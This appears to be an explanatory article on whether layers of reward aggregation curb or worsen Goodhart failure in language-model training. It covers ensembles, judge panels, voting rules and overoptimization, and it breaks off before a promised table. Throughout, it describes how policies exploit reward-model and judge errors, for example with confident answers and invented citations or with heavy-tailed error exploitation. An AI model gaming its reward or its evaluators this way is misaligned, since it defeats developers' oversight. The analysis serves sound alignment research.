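# Does adding learned layers of reward aggregation reduce or worsen Goodhart failure?

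## What is Goodhart failure, and what counts as a layer of aggregation?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, trace it to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a pattern seen in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The law matters in artificial intelligence because developers can rarely measure what they want from a system directly, so they train it on a proxy score. Training is a search for ways to raise that score, and some of those ways exploit mistakes in the score instead of doing the job better.

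The score being optimized is the *proxy*, and what the designers want is the *target*. *Goodhart failure* occurs when optimizing the proxy stops improving the target or makes it worse. *Overoptimization* is the measured form of this failure, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the target score falls. A common response is to combine several proxies using a rule, the *aggregator*, whose weights may be learned. Each aggregator applied to a set of scores is one *layer*. It isn't obvious that adding layers helps, because the combined score is still a proxy and training can still exploit its errors.

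Suppose a developer trains an assistant to answer questions from the public. The target is the answer that a patient, well-informed reader would choose. Separate reward models score each answer's helpfulness, accuracy and brevity, and the aggregator adds the scores with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the helpfulness model overrates a confident tone and the accuracy model cannot detect invented citations, training will tend towards short, confident answers with invented citations, which raise the total score but leave the reader worse off.

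A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number. It learns from people's choices between two answers to the same question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the standard assumption that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the comparisons don't determine where zero is on the scale. The choice of zero can matter when scores are combined. If every accuracy score were two points lower, a weighted sum would still rank the answers in the same order, but a rule that takes each answer's lowest score might end up using accuracy alone. Some developers replace reward models with *judges*, language models that score answers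 according to written instructions and have their own scales.

### How optimization presses on a score

The simplest way to optimize against a score is best-of-n sampling. The assistant writes n answers to a question, the aggregator scores them all, and the user sees the top one. The assistant doesn't change. A larger n gives more chances of finding a good answer, but also of finding one that the scorers overrate.

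Policy-gradient training changes the assistant, which is treated here as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The algorithm samples answers, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored better than expected. The difference between an answer's score and the expected score is its *advantage*. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a second network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO also limits each update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that PPO's objective goes flat once a sampled action's probability has moved far enough in the desired direction, so one lucky sample cannot change the policy too much.

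Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function. It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in that paper) and compares them with each other:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

When every answer in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the reward, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. When one answer in 64 scores 1 and the rest score 0, that answer's advantage is about 7.9, compared with 1 for each high-scoring answer when half the group scores 1. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare high-scoring answer, whether it succeeded or merely fooled a scorer.

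The normalization also interferes with aggregation. In a group of two answers, GRPO gives the better one an advantage of 1 whether it wins by one point on accuracy alone or by one point each on accuracy and brevity, because GRPO normalizes the summed score. *GDPO* (2026) addresses this by normalizing each reward separately before adding them, which gives 1 and 2 in these two cases, and then rescaling over the whole batch. So part of the combining rule can be in the training algorithm, where a developer comparing aggregators might overlook it.

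Researchers usually measure how much optimization has taken place by how far the policy has moved from where it started. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's answers of log(new probability / old probability). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours answers that the old one would seldom have given. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Training often includes a KL penalty, so that the policy maximizes expected score − τ × KL, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000.

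### The first careful measurement

By 2022, researchers had often seen overoptimization but had not measured it carefully, because tracking the target required too many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the target. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured the gold score as optimization proceeded. Many later experiments use this design.

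The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the starting score to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning (with PPO): R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how fast the target improves at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Each optimization method has its own pair of values. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β, and is gone by d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is gone at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope, as its authors acknowledge. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

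Larger proxy reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for all sizes while β fell as the reward model grew, so the peak is higher and comes at a larger KL divergence. More training data also helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Larger policies gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Two other findings matter for comparing aggregators. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, so KL is a poor measure of optimization across methods. A KL penalty worked much like early stopping in that it did not raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

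These numbers are dated, since they come from GPT-3-era models. The gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between its scores and what people want. The true reward also doesn't always rise and then fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports a drop in the true reward in 19.3% of experiments across a large sweep of small simulated environments, such as grid worlds. That percentage depends on how the researchers made their proxies, by blending the true reward with a random one in varying proportions, so it shouldn't be read as a rate for language models. The result does show that an imperfect proxy can be fully optimized without the true reward falling. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of the book, still regards overoptimization as unavoidable when the reward is a learned model of human preferences.

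### Why the target falls, and when a proxy is hackable

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for noise, so the top-scoring answer is likely to be one whose scoring error happened to be favourable. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches unusual cases where the old relation between proxy and target no longer holds. For example, shorter answers may ordinarily be better, but optimizing for brevity can reduce them to a single word. In causal Goodhart, an intervention raises the proxy without acting on whatever produced the target, such as adding citations to an answer because good answers tend to have them. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals manipulates the proxy or exploits the way others select on it.

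Regressional Goodhart alone need not make the target decline. Suppose the proxy is the target plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the expected gain in the target is the gain in the proxy multiplied by Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, the target's expected gain is half the proxy's, however hard one optimizes. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in their curves mainly to extremal Goodhart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which further optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution. Long tails, meaning occasional enormous errors, favour the strong law. Averaging several scorers should shrink the noise, but only to the extent that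 they make different errors.

A stricter test is whether a proxy could ever mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a target *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy score but lowers the expected target score. Their example of a cleaning robot also shows that equal weights can be safe for one target and unsafe for a similar one. If a clean attic is worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2, and the proxy counts clean rooms, then no set of clean rooms has a higher count but a lower value than another. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom beats cleaning the kitchen on the count (2 to 1) but is worth less (2.5 to 3).

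Even the safe case is safe only if the robot never acts at random. A robot that always cleans the attic scores 1 on the count and delivers a value of 1, while a robot that cleans only the kitchen, nine days in ten, scores 0.9 and delivers 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy identically. For finite sets of policies, other unhackable proxies exist, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected.

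A weighted sum of reward functions is itself a reward function, so the theorem applies to the output of such a layer as it does to a single score. No choice of weights can make the proxy unhackable unless it reproduces the target's ranking. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may still lead to good behaviour in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition for proxies that correlate with the target under a reference policy. In the form given by *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the target than the reference policy did. By an analogous standard, a best-of-n run would count as hacking only past d = α/β, where the whole gain has been lost, whereas Goodhart failure begins earlier, at the peak.

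### Four things that people call a layer

The word "layer" can mean at least four arrangements, which differ most in what they add to the original scores. Evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to another.

| Kind of layer | In the running example | Fresh information about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule over scores | Average the three scores, or take the lowest | None, beyond the designer's choice of rule |
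| Rule fitted to labelled data | Find the weights that best predict readers' choices, then freeze them | The readers' choices |
| Weights that an outer loop adjusts during training | Every thousand steps, shift the weights towards whatever most improved a separate audit score | The audit score |
| Scorer that evaluates or corrects other scorers | A judge reviews the accuracy model's scores and overrules some of them | Whatever the judge can detect that the accuracy model cannot |

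Some fixed rules are fairly cautious. Liu and colleagues describe the plain mean of several reward models and a version that subtracts λ × s, where s measures the score's uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. The outer loop chooses the weights using a score called the *outer objective*, which is one more proxy that training can exploit.

It can be hard to tell whether a correction changes the rule for combining scores or the scores themselves. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* keeps retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers, mixed with 10% of older data. Any benefit comes from a better scorer rather than from the way scores are combined. Similarly, a judge that corrects scores may do no better than the same judge scoring the answers directly.

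### The question, stated precisely

To judge whether a layer helps, we can hold the set of scores and the amount of optimization pressure fixed, then check whether a policy trained on the layer's output reaches a higher or lower target value than one trained without the layer. The natural baselines for training without the layer are the best single score and the plain average of the scores.

A fair comparison holds optimization pressure fixed by using one optimization method and matching the runs on the KL divergence they reach. Keeping τ the same is not enough, because a layer that doubles the spread of the scores has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. The policy then moves further from the reference policy, regardless of the quality of the aggregation rule.

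The answer can also change with the amount of optimization pressure. For example, two aggregators might follow the best-of-n curve, a sharp one with α = 1 and β = 0.25 and a cautious one with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. At n = 4, the sharp aggregator has the higher target gain, 0.64 against 0.57. The gains are equal at around n = 15. At n = 1,000, the cautious aggregator's gain is 1.35, while the sharp one's is past its peak and down to 0.95. Someone who tested only at n = 4 would therefore pick the sharp aggregator, which is the worse choice for optimizing beyond about n = 15.

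## When does combining several flawed scores cancel their errors?

The score that a judge or reward model gives an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error, so the average of several scores is the true quality plus the average error. Whether averaging helps depends on how large the average error tends to be and on what happens when someone picks answers for their high average scores.

### How much error averaging removes

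Suppose that each of J judges makes errors that average out to zero over the possible answers to a question and have variance σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the summed errors is the J individual variances, each σ², plus J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Dividing the sum by J divides its variance by J², which gives

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

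Averaging reduces the variance to σ²/J if the errors are independent (ρ = 0), but doesn't reduce it at all if they are identical (ρ = 1). Real panels are somewhere in between. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.75 for two judges, 0.625 for four and 0.55 for ten, and adding more judges never brings it below 0.5.

The *effective number of judges*, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance. With ρ = 0.5, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) estimates that a real panel of four judges from three model families was equivalent to about 1.5.

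A plain average can also be worse than its best member. If two judges have independent errors with variances 1 and 4, the error of their average has variance (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25. The developer would do better to drop the noisy judge or give it less weight.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a common-mode part, c, which all the judges share, and a judge-specific part, u. They measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and the panel's mean. When the parts are independent of each other,

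- variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The common-mode part doesn't appear in the disagreement formula, because it moves every score and the mean by the same amount. A developer who chooses the panel with less disagreement can therefore end up with much more error. Suppose four judges have Var(c) = 0.9 and Var(u) = 0.1. Their expected disagreement is only 0.075, but the variance of their average error is 0.925. Swapping the two values gives a panel with nine times the disagreement (0.675) and about a third of the error variance (0.325). Discarding answers on which judges disagree has a similar weakness, because it keeps the answers that fool every judge in the same way.

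Analyzing the scores more cleverly can't recover the common-mode error either. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding to the true quality any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero, then subtracting h from every judge's error. This leaves every score unchanged. For example, scores of 8, 8, 7 and 9 could come from an answer of quality 8 with errors of 0, 0, −1 and 1, or from an answer of quality 5 with errors of 3, 3, 2 and 4. An aggregator that receives only these scores can't tell the two cases apart, however many layers it has. Telling them apart requires outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors behave.

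Outside evidence might be human ratings or a program that checks answers, but it has errors of its own. If a developer measures every judge against one noisy reference, the reference's noise looks like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors solve this problem, because comparing the errors measured against each reference cancels the noise. Finding two such references is harder. The two learned references they tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one must be a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts. Their method for certifying a limit on a panel's error was also too weak to be useful with their 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that it would need roughly 100,000.

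### What happens when one picks the top score

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimate should disappoint on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is the same effect as regressional Goodhart. In one of their examples, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all truly worth zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, which remained true after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007.

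As the number of candidates grows, the Winner's score overstates its quality by more, but the increase is slow. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected maximum of K standard normal errors as 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The paper examines language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. The final version's score exceeded its accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

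Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for a panel of judges. If v is the variance of the average error, and the errors have tails no thicker than a normal distribution's, then the best-scoring of K answers satisfies

expected overstatement ≤ average offset + √(2v log K)

An answer's overstatement is its score minus its true quality, and the offset is any leniency that applies equally to all answers to the question. The bound follows from the fact that, for any positive t, the largest of K errors is at most (1/t) × log(sum of exp(t × error)). Taking expectations gives a limit of (log K)/t + tv/2, which is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v). The chosen answer's error can't exceed the largest error, so the limit applies to it too. A similar argument shows that the chosen answer's quality is, on average, at most 2√(2v log K) below that of the best candidate.

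With a panel equivalent to m independent judges, a developer can search K^m candidates under the same bound on overstatement that a single judge gives for K. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, replacing one judge with four therefore raises the number of candidates from 16 to about 84, and adding more judges can raise it to at most 256.

A score can overstate quality without causing harm, though. Suppose true quality and each judge's errors are independent normal variables with variance 1, and the developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers. The expected results are as follows.

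| Panel | Variance of average error | True quality of chosen answer | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Four judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| Four independent judges | 0.25 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| Perfect scorer | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |

Moving from one judge to four at ρ = 0.5 cuts overstatement by 31% but improves the chosen answer by only 11%. A developer who sees overstatement fall therefore can't infer that the answers have improved by as much. The errors here are purely regressional, so more search never lowers the chosen answer's true quality, even with one judge.

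Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is to shrink each estimate towards a prior expectation, with less reliable estimates shrunk more. If all the candidates' scores are equally reliable, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the developer picks the same winner but has a better forecast of its quality. A layer that shrinks scores can improve the choice only if it has information about which scores are less reliable.

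### Where the bound stops applying

A small error variance doesn't guarantee thin tails. A panel might overrate one kind of answer by 10 points, but the assistant might produce such answers only once in 10,000 attempts. These answers would add only about 0.01 to the error variance. With v = 0.01, the formula would limit overstatement to 0.43 for a search over 10,000 candidates, yet that search has a 63% chance of finding an answer the panel overrates by 10 points. The formula fails here because v has to cover the tails as well as the typical spread, and the tails are hard to measure from ordinary samples.

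It also matters which answers the panel overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exact example with a handful of possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31 before optimization. When the proxy overrated rare, bad outputs, best-of-n sampling first raised the true reward to about 0.68 and then lowered it towards 0.10, so stopping early helps. When the proxy's biggest error was on an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start, and stopping early doesn't help.

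Some standard precautions also fail to remove systematic error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with no noise in which the fitted model has the wrong shape. The model recommends an extreme treatment and predicts a result comparable to the best achievable one, but the actual result is zero. Testing on held-out data doesn't help, because the recommended treatment is unlike the held-out cases, which resemble the old data. A panel of judges that share a blind spot could mislead a developer in the same way.

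Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors stayed within their bounds in all 120 settings, often by a wide margin. The theory extends to searches that adapt to earlier scores, as long as the errors stay equally well behaved given the search's history so far. The guarantee doesn't cover policy training, which can break that condition.

### What a large ensemble converges to

The most encouraging result for policy training is a theorem from researchers at Apple. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging n reward models brings the trained policy's expected gold reward towards that of a policy trained on the gold reward. The gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models halves the bound on the gap.

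The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from a distribution whose average is the gold reward. Their errors are therefore independent and average zero, so the cross-terms between models vanish from the expected squared distance between the ensemble's scores and the gold scores. Only each model's own squared error remains, and with n models the expected squared distance is 1/n of a single model's. The loss in gold reward is at most a constant times the distance itself.

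So the theorem assumes there is no common-mode error. If the models instead average to the gold reward plus a bias b that varies between answers, the same argument shows convergence to the policy that is best for gold plus b. Adding models stabilizes the training signal around the average reward model, which may differ from the gold reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave systematic bias to future work.

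Bias matters more when the KL penalty is weak. With penalty strength τ, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales. Overrating an answer by 0.5 points therefore multiplies its odds against a correctly scored answer by about 1.6 when τ = 1, and by about 148 when τ = 0.1. For scores between −1 and 1, the bound in the theorem's proof also includes a factor of e^(2/τ)/τ, which is about 7 at τ = 1 and nearly 5 billion at τ = 0.1. The true gap may be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem guarantees little when the penalty is weak, which is when overoptimization is most likely.

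Monteiro Paes and colleagues also describe one way a systematic bias could arise. Suppose annotators compare helpful answers with each other and refusals with each other, but never a helpful answer with a refusal. Raising every helpful answer's score by 100 would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged, so the data can't determine how the two groups compare. Ten reward models trained on these comparisons could fit them perfectly and still have arbitrary gaps between the groups. Averaging would help if the gaps scattered around the right value, but the data doesn't ensure that they do.

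### When errors are occasionally enormous

The convergence theorem requires bounded rewards, and Afrin and Shihab's bound requires thin tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what can happen without such conditions. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Power laws meet this definition, but normal distributions are light-tailed.

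Their main result is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some other policy gets an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error exceeding x is 1/x³ for x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a hundred answers raises the average error by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution, the same increase would require at least 112 nats.

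A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves on average, so a policy can still collect a huge reward on rare occasions while otherwise behaving almost exactly as before. Kwa and colleagues call it *catastrophic Goodhart* when the proxy reward becomes arbitrarily high but the true value is no better than at the start. They show that policies with this outcome exist, but they don't show that training will find them.

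The average of several independent heavy-tailed errors is still heavy-tailed, because a very large sum most likely comes from one extreme error rather than several moderate ones. For four judges with the 1/x³ tail, the average exceeds a large x roughly when one judge's error exceeds 4x. The chance of that is about 4 × 1/(4x)³, or 1/(16x³), so extreme errors are 16 times rarer than with one judge, but their frequency still falls off as 1/x³. If we repeat the calculation for errors above 1,000 with four judges, the policy needs about 0.18 nats of KL divergence to gain 15, up from 0.15 nats with one.

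Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models, the larger of which had 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial text that the larger model would overrate. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have taken about 13 nats for a gain of about 0.02, which is far from catastrophic Goodhart. Both models were small by today's standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

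If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty makes the target rise without limit, assuming quality has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw the target fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so that the most overrated answers tend to be bad. In an example they give, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only middling answers have any error. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers, because a large error is more likely than exceptional quality.

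*Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the score distribution's upper tail for each prompt and uses it to choose between aggressive and cautious selection. But the tail's shape doesn't show how much of it is error. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses an audit set with known outcomes to check whether higher-ranked answers are better, including at the very top. This seems more promising as a safeguard because it uses the outside evidence that the identification result shows is needed.

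### What a second layer adds

Stacked layers of weighted sums are equivalent to a single weighted sum. If a lower layer computes three group scores as weighted sums and an upper layer takes a weighted sum of those, a developer can multiply the weights through and get the same total from one layer. This holds at any depth, even when the weights are learned, as long as nothing nonlinear happens between the layers. Rescaling scores within each batch or converting them to pass/fail verdicts would break the equivalence.

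Grouping can still lead to better weights. Suppose five judges come from one model family, and their errors each have variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.9. A sixth judge has independent errors of the same variance. The plain average of all six has an error variance of about 0.67. Averaging the five first, then averaging that result with the sixth, reduces it to 0.48. The improvement comes entirely from giving the sixth judge a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.1 each, and a single layer could use the same weights. If all six judges were independent, the same grouping would raise the variance from 0.17 to 0.30.

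If the weights sum to 1, they can't remove an error that affects all the judges equally. When every score is 3 points too high, so is the total. Weights could cancel a shared bias that affects some judges more than others. If judge A has the full bias and judge B has half of it, then twice B's score minus A's score contains none. But the developer has to know these proportions to choose the weights, and the weights also amplify the judges' own errors. If those errors are independent and each has variance 1, the combination's error has variance 5.

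Layers of majority votes behave differently, because each vote discards information. Suppose nine judges each give a correct verdict 70% of the time, independently. A single majority vote of all nine is correct 90.1% of the time. If the judges vote in three groups of three, each group is correct 78.4% of the time, and a majority of the groups is correct 88.0% of the time.

The two systems differ only when the vote is five to four. Of the 126 ways in which exactly five judges can be right, 27 put three of them in one group and one in each of the others, so the correct side loses two groups to one. Four correct judges can also win in 27 ways, by taking two groups two to one. When each judge is right more than half the time, five correct verdicts are more likely than four, so grouping causes more errors than it corrects.

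*Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) credits a 1989 paper by Boland with the general proof that indirect majorities, where groups vote and the majority of groups decides, are less reliable than direct ones when voters are better than chance. Boland also showed that many small groups do better than a few large ones. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021) extends the comparison to any number of layers and proves that, for large electorates, the loss in reliability is greatest when the number of groups equals the number of voters in each. When voters are worse than chance, the direct vote is wrong more often than the indirect one.

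These proofs assume independent voters who are equally competent and always vote. Böttcher and Kernell find that layered voting often beats direct voting when competence and abstention vary together between groups. Correlated errors can also favor layered voting. Suppose seven judges are each right 70% of the time, but five of them are copies of one model and always agree. The copies decide every direct vote, so the panel is right 70% of the time. Grouping the copies together and leaving each other judge in its own group raises this to 78.4%. A single vote with suitable weights would again do just as well.

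### Minimums, caps and gates

Nonlinear rules can change which errors are worth exploiting. If the rule takes the lowest score, an answer gains from an error only if every judge overrates it. For four independent judges with the 1/x³ tail, the chance that the minimum error exceeds x is 1/x¹², compared with about 1/(16x³) for the average. At x = 10, that is one in a trillion instead of about one in 16,000. A 1/x¹² tail is still heavy, but exploiting it would require finding answers that all four judges overrate at once.

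Taking the minimum lets one unduly harsh judge give a good answer a low score. The minimum is also noisier than the average when errors are ordinary. With four independent standard normal errors, its variance is 0.49, compared with 0.25 for the average. A developer has reason to prefer the minimum if they fear rare, extreme overrating by individual judges, but should prefer the average if they mostly face everyday noise. Neither rule helps with errors that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by 3 points, the mean, median and minimum all rise by 3.

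A cap limits how much any one score can contribute. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart but can also misstate the target. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Capping each of four judges' scores before averaging them prevents one huge error from dominating the result. If the cap is applied only after averaging, a single judge's error can still push an answer to the maximum score.

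Gating is an aggregation rule that gives credit for one score only if another condition holds. It prevents an assistant from making up for poor accuracy with extra helpfulness, as long as the accuracy score is right. If that score is wrong, the assistant gains more from the error with the gate than without it. For example, suppose an answer with invented citations deserves 3 for accuracy but gets 9, along with 8 for helpfulness and 7 for brevity. In the weighted sum from the running example, the accuracy error adds 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points. If the developer adds a rule that any answer scoring below 5 for accuracy gets nothing, the same error raises the total from 0 to 8.1.

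## Do ensembles of reward models hold up when a model is trained against them?

The statistics of averaging mostly describe choosing among answers from a fixed assistant. Training is a harder test, because the assistant changes and may start to produce answers unlike any the reward models learned from. An *ensemble* is a set of reward models with a rule for combining their scores into one. In the first experiments, ensembles looked close to a cure for overoptimization, but later results have been less encouraging.

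### Three rules for combining reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules:

- The *mean* rule takes the average of the scores.
- The *worst-case* rule takes the lowest score.
- The *uncertainty-weighted* rule takes the average minus λ × the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose five reward models each give a good answer 2.5, but give a bad answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 because it fools the fifth model. The mean rule scores the bad answer higher, at 3 against 2.5. The worst-case rule gives the bad answer 2, and the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5 gives it 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so both of these conservative rules rank the good answer higher. They also leave little to gain from fooling one model. If the other four scores stay at 2, raising the fifth can add at most 0.125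 to the uncertainty-weighted total, because past 3.25 the penalty grows faster than the average. Under the mean rule, the total keeps rising as the fifth score rises.

The conservative rules work only if some of the models don't overrate a bad response. Afrin and Shihab showed that an error shared by all five models causes no disagreement, so the uncertainty penalty can't detect it.

The worst-case rule also requires the models' scores to share a zero point, which preference data doesn't supply. To address this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero. The same problem arises in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy implies a reward for each answer, proportional to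 log(new probability / old probability). *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to the implied rewards of several such policies, after subtracting each policy's average implied reward on a set of recorded answers to the same prompt.

### The case for conservative rules

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large gold model takes the place of human judges. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. They differed only in their random seeds, which set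 the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models reached a final gold score about 30% higher than single models on average, and about 75% higher with flipped labels. None of the three rules led to overoptimization when the labels were clean. When labels were flipped, the gold score eventually fell with the mean rule but not with the conservative rules.

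In reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. With flipped labels, the mean rule did best with a penalty of 0.1.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during PPO training. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times under the mean rule but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. This suggests that the mean rule failed because the policy found answers that some of the models scored too highly and others did not. Going from four models to five made little difference, and ensembles still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy.

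However, the experiment left out an important source of shared error, systematic bias in the preference data. Human annotators may consistently prefer longer answers, for example, whereas random flips don't favour any particular kind of answer. Because the gold model both labelled the data and scored the results, any bias it had learned from people counted as part of the target. The five models could still share errors from their common pretraining.

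### Diversity that begins in pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant. The third task was to write news summaries consistent with the source, and models trained to judge whether one text follows from another scored the results. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each one five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

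The 25 models performed about equally well on ordinary test data. On Reddit summaries, for example, the largest ones predicted human choices with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Their scores diverged once optimization began. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points above the starting average. The gain was 1.96 points when measured with models that shared its pretraining, and 1.68 points with models that had different pretraining. The models with the same pretraining therefore revealed an overstatement of 0.25 points, less than half the 0.53 points revealed by the others.

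An ensemble whose members share their pretraining misses many errors that a more varied ensemble would catch. In tests with the largest reward models, ensembles of five averaged their scores to pick the best of 64 summaries. The chosen summary beat the original policy's summary 90.0% of the time when the members had different pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single reward model chose instead.

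The differences were larger in reinforcement learning. The table shows how a larger T5 reward model scored policies trained on the assistant task with the smallest reward models and the mean rule. Optimization gets stronger as the KL penalty falls.

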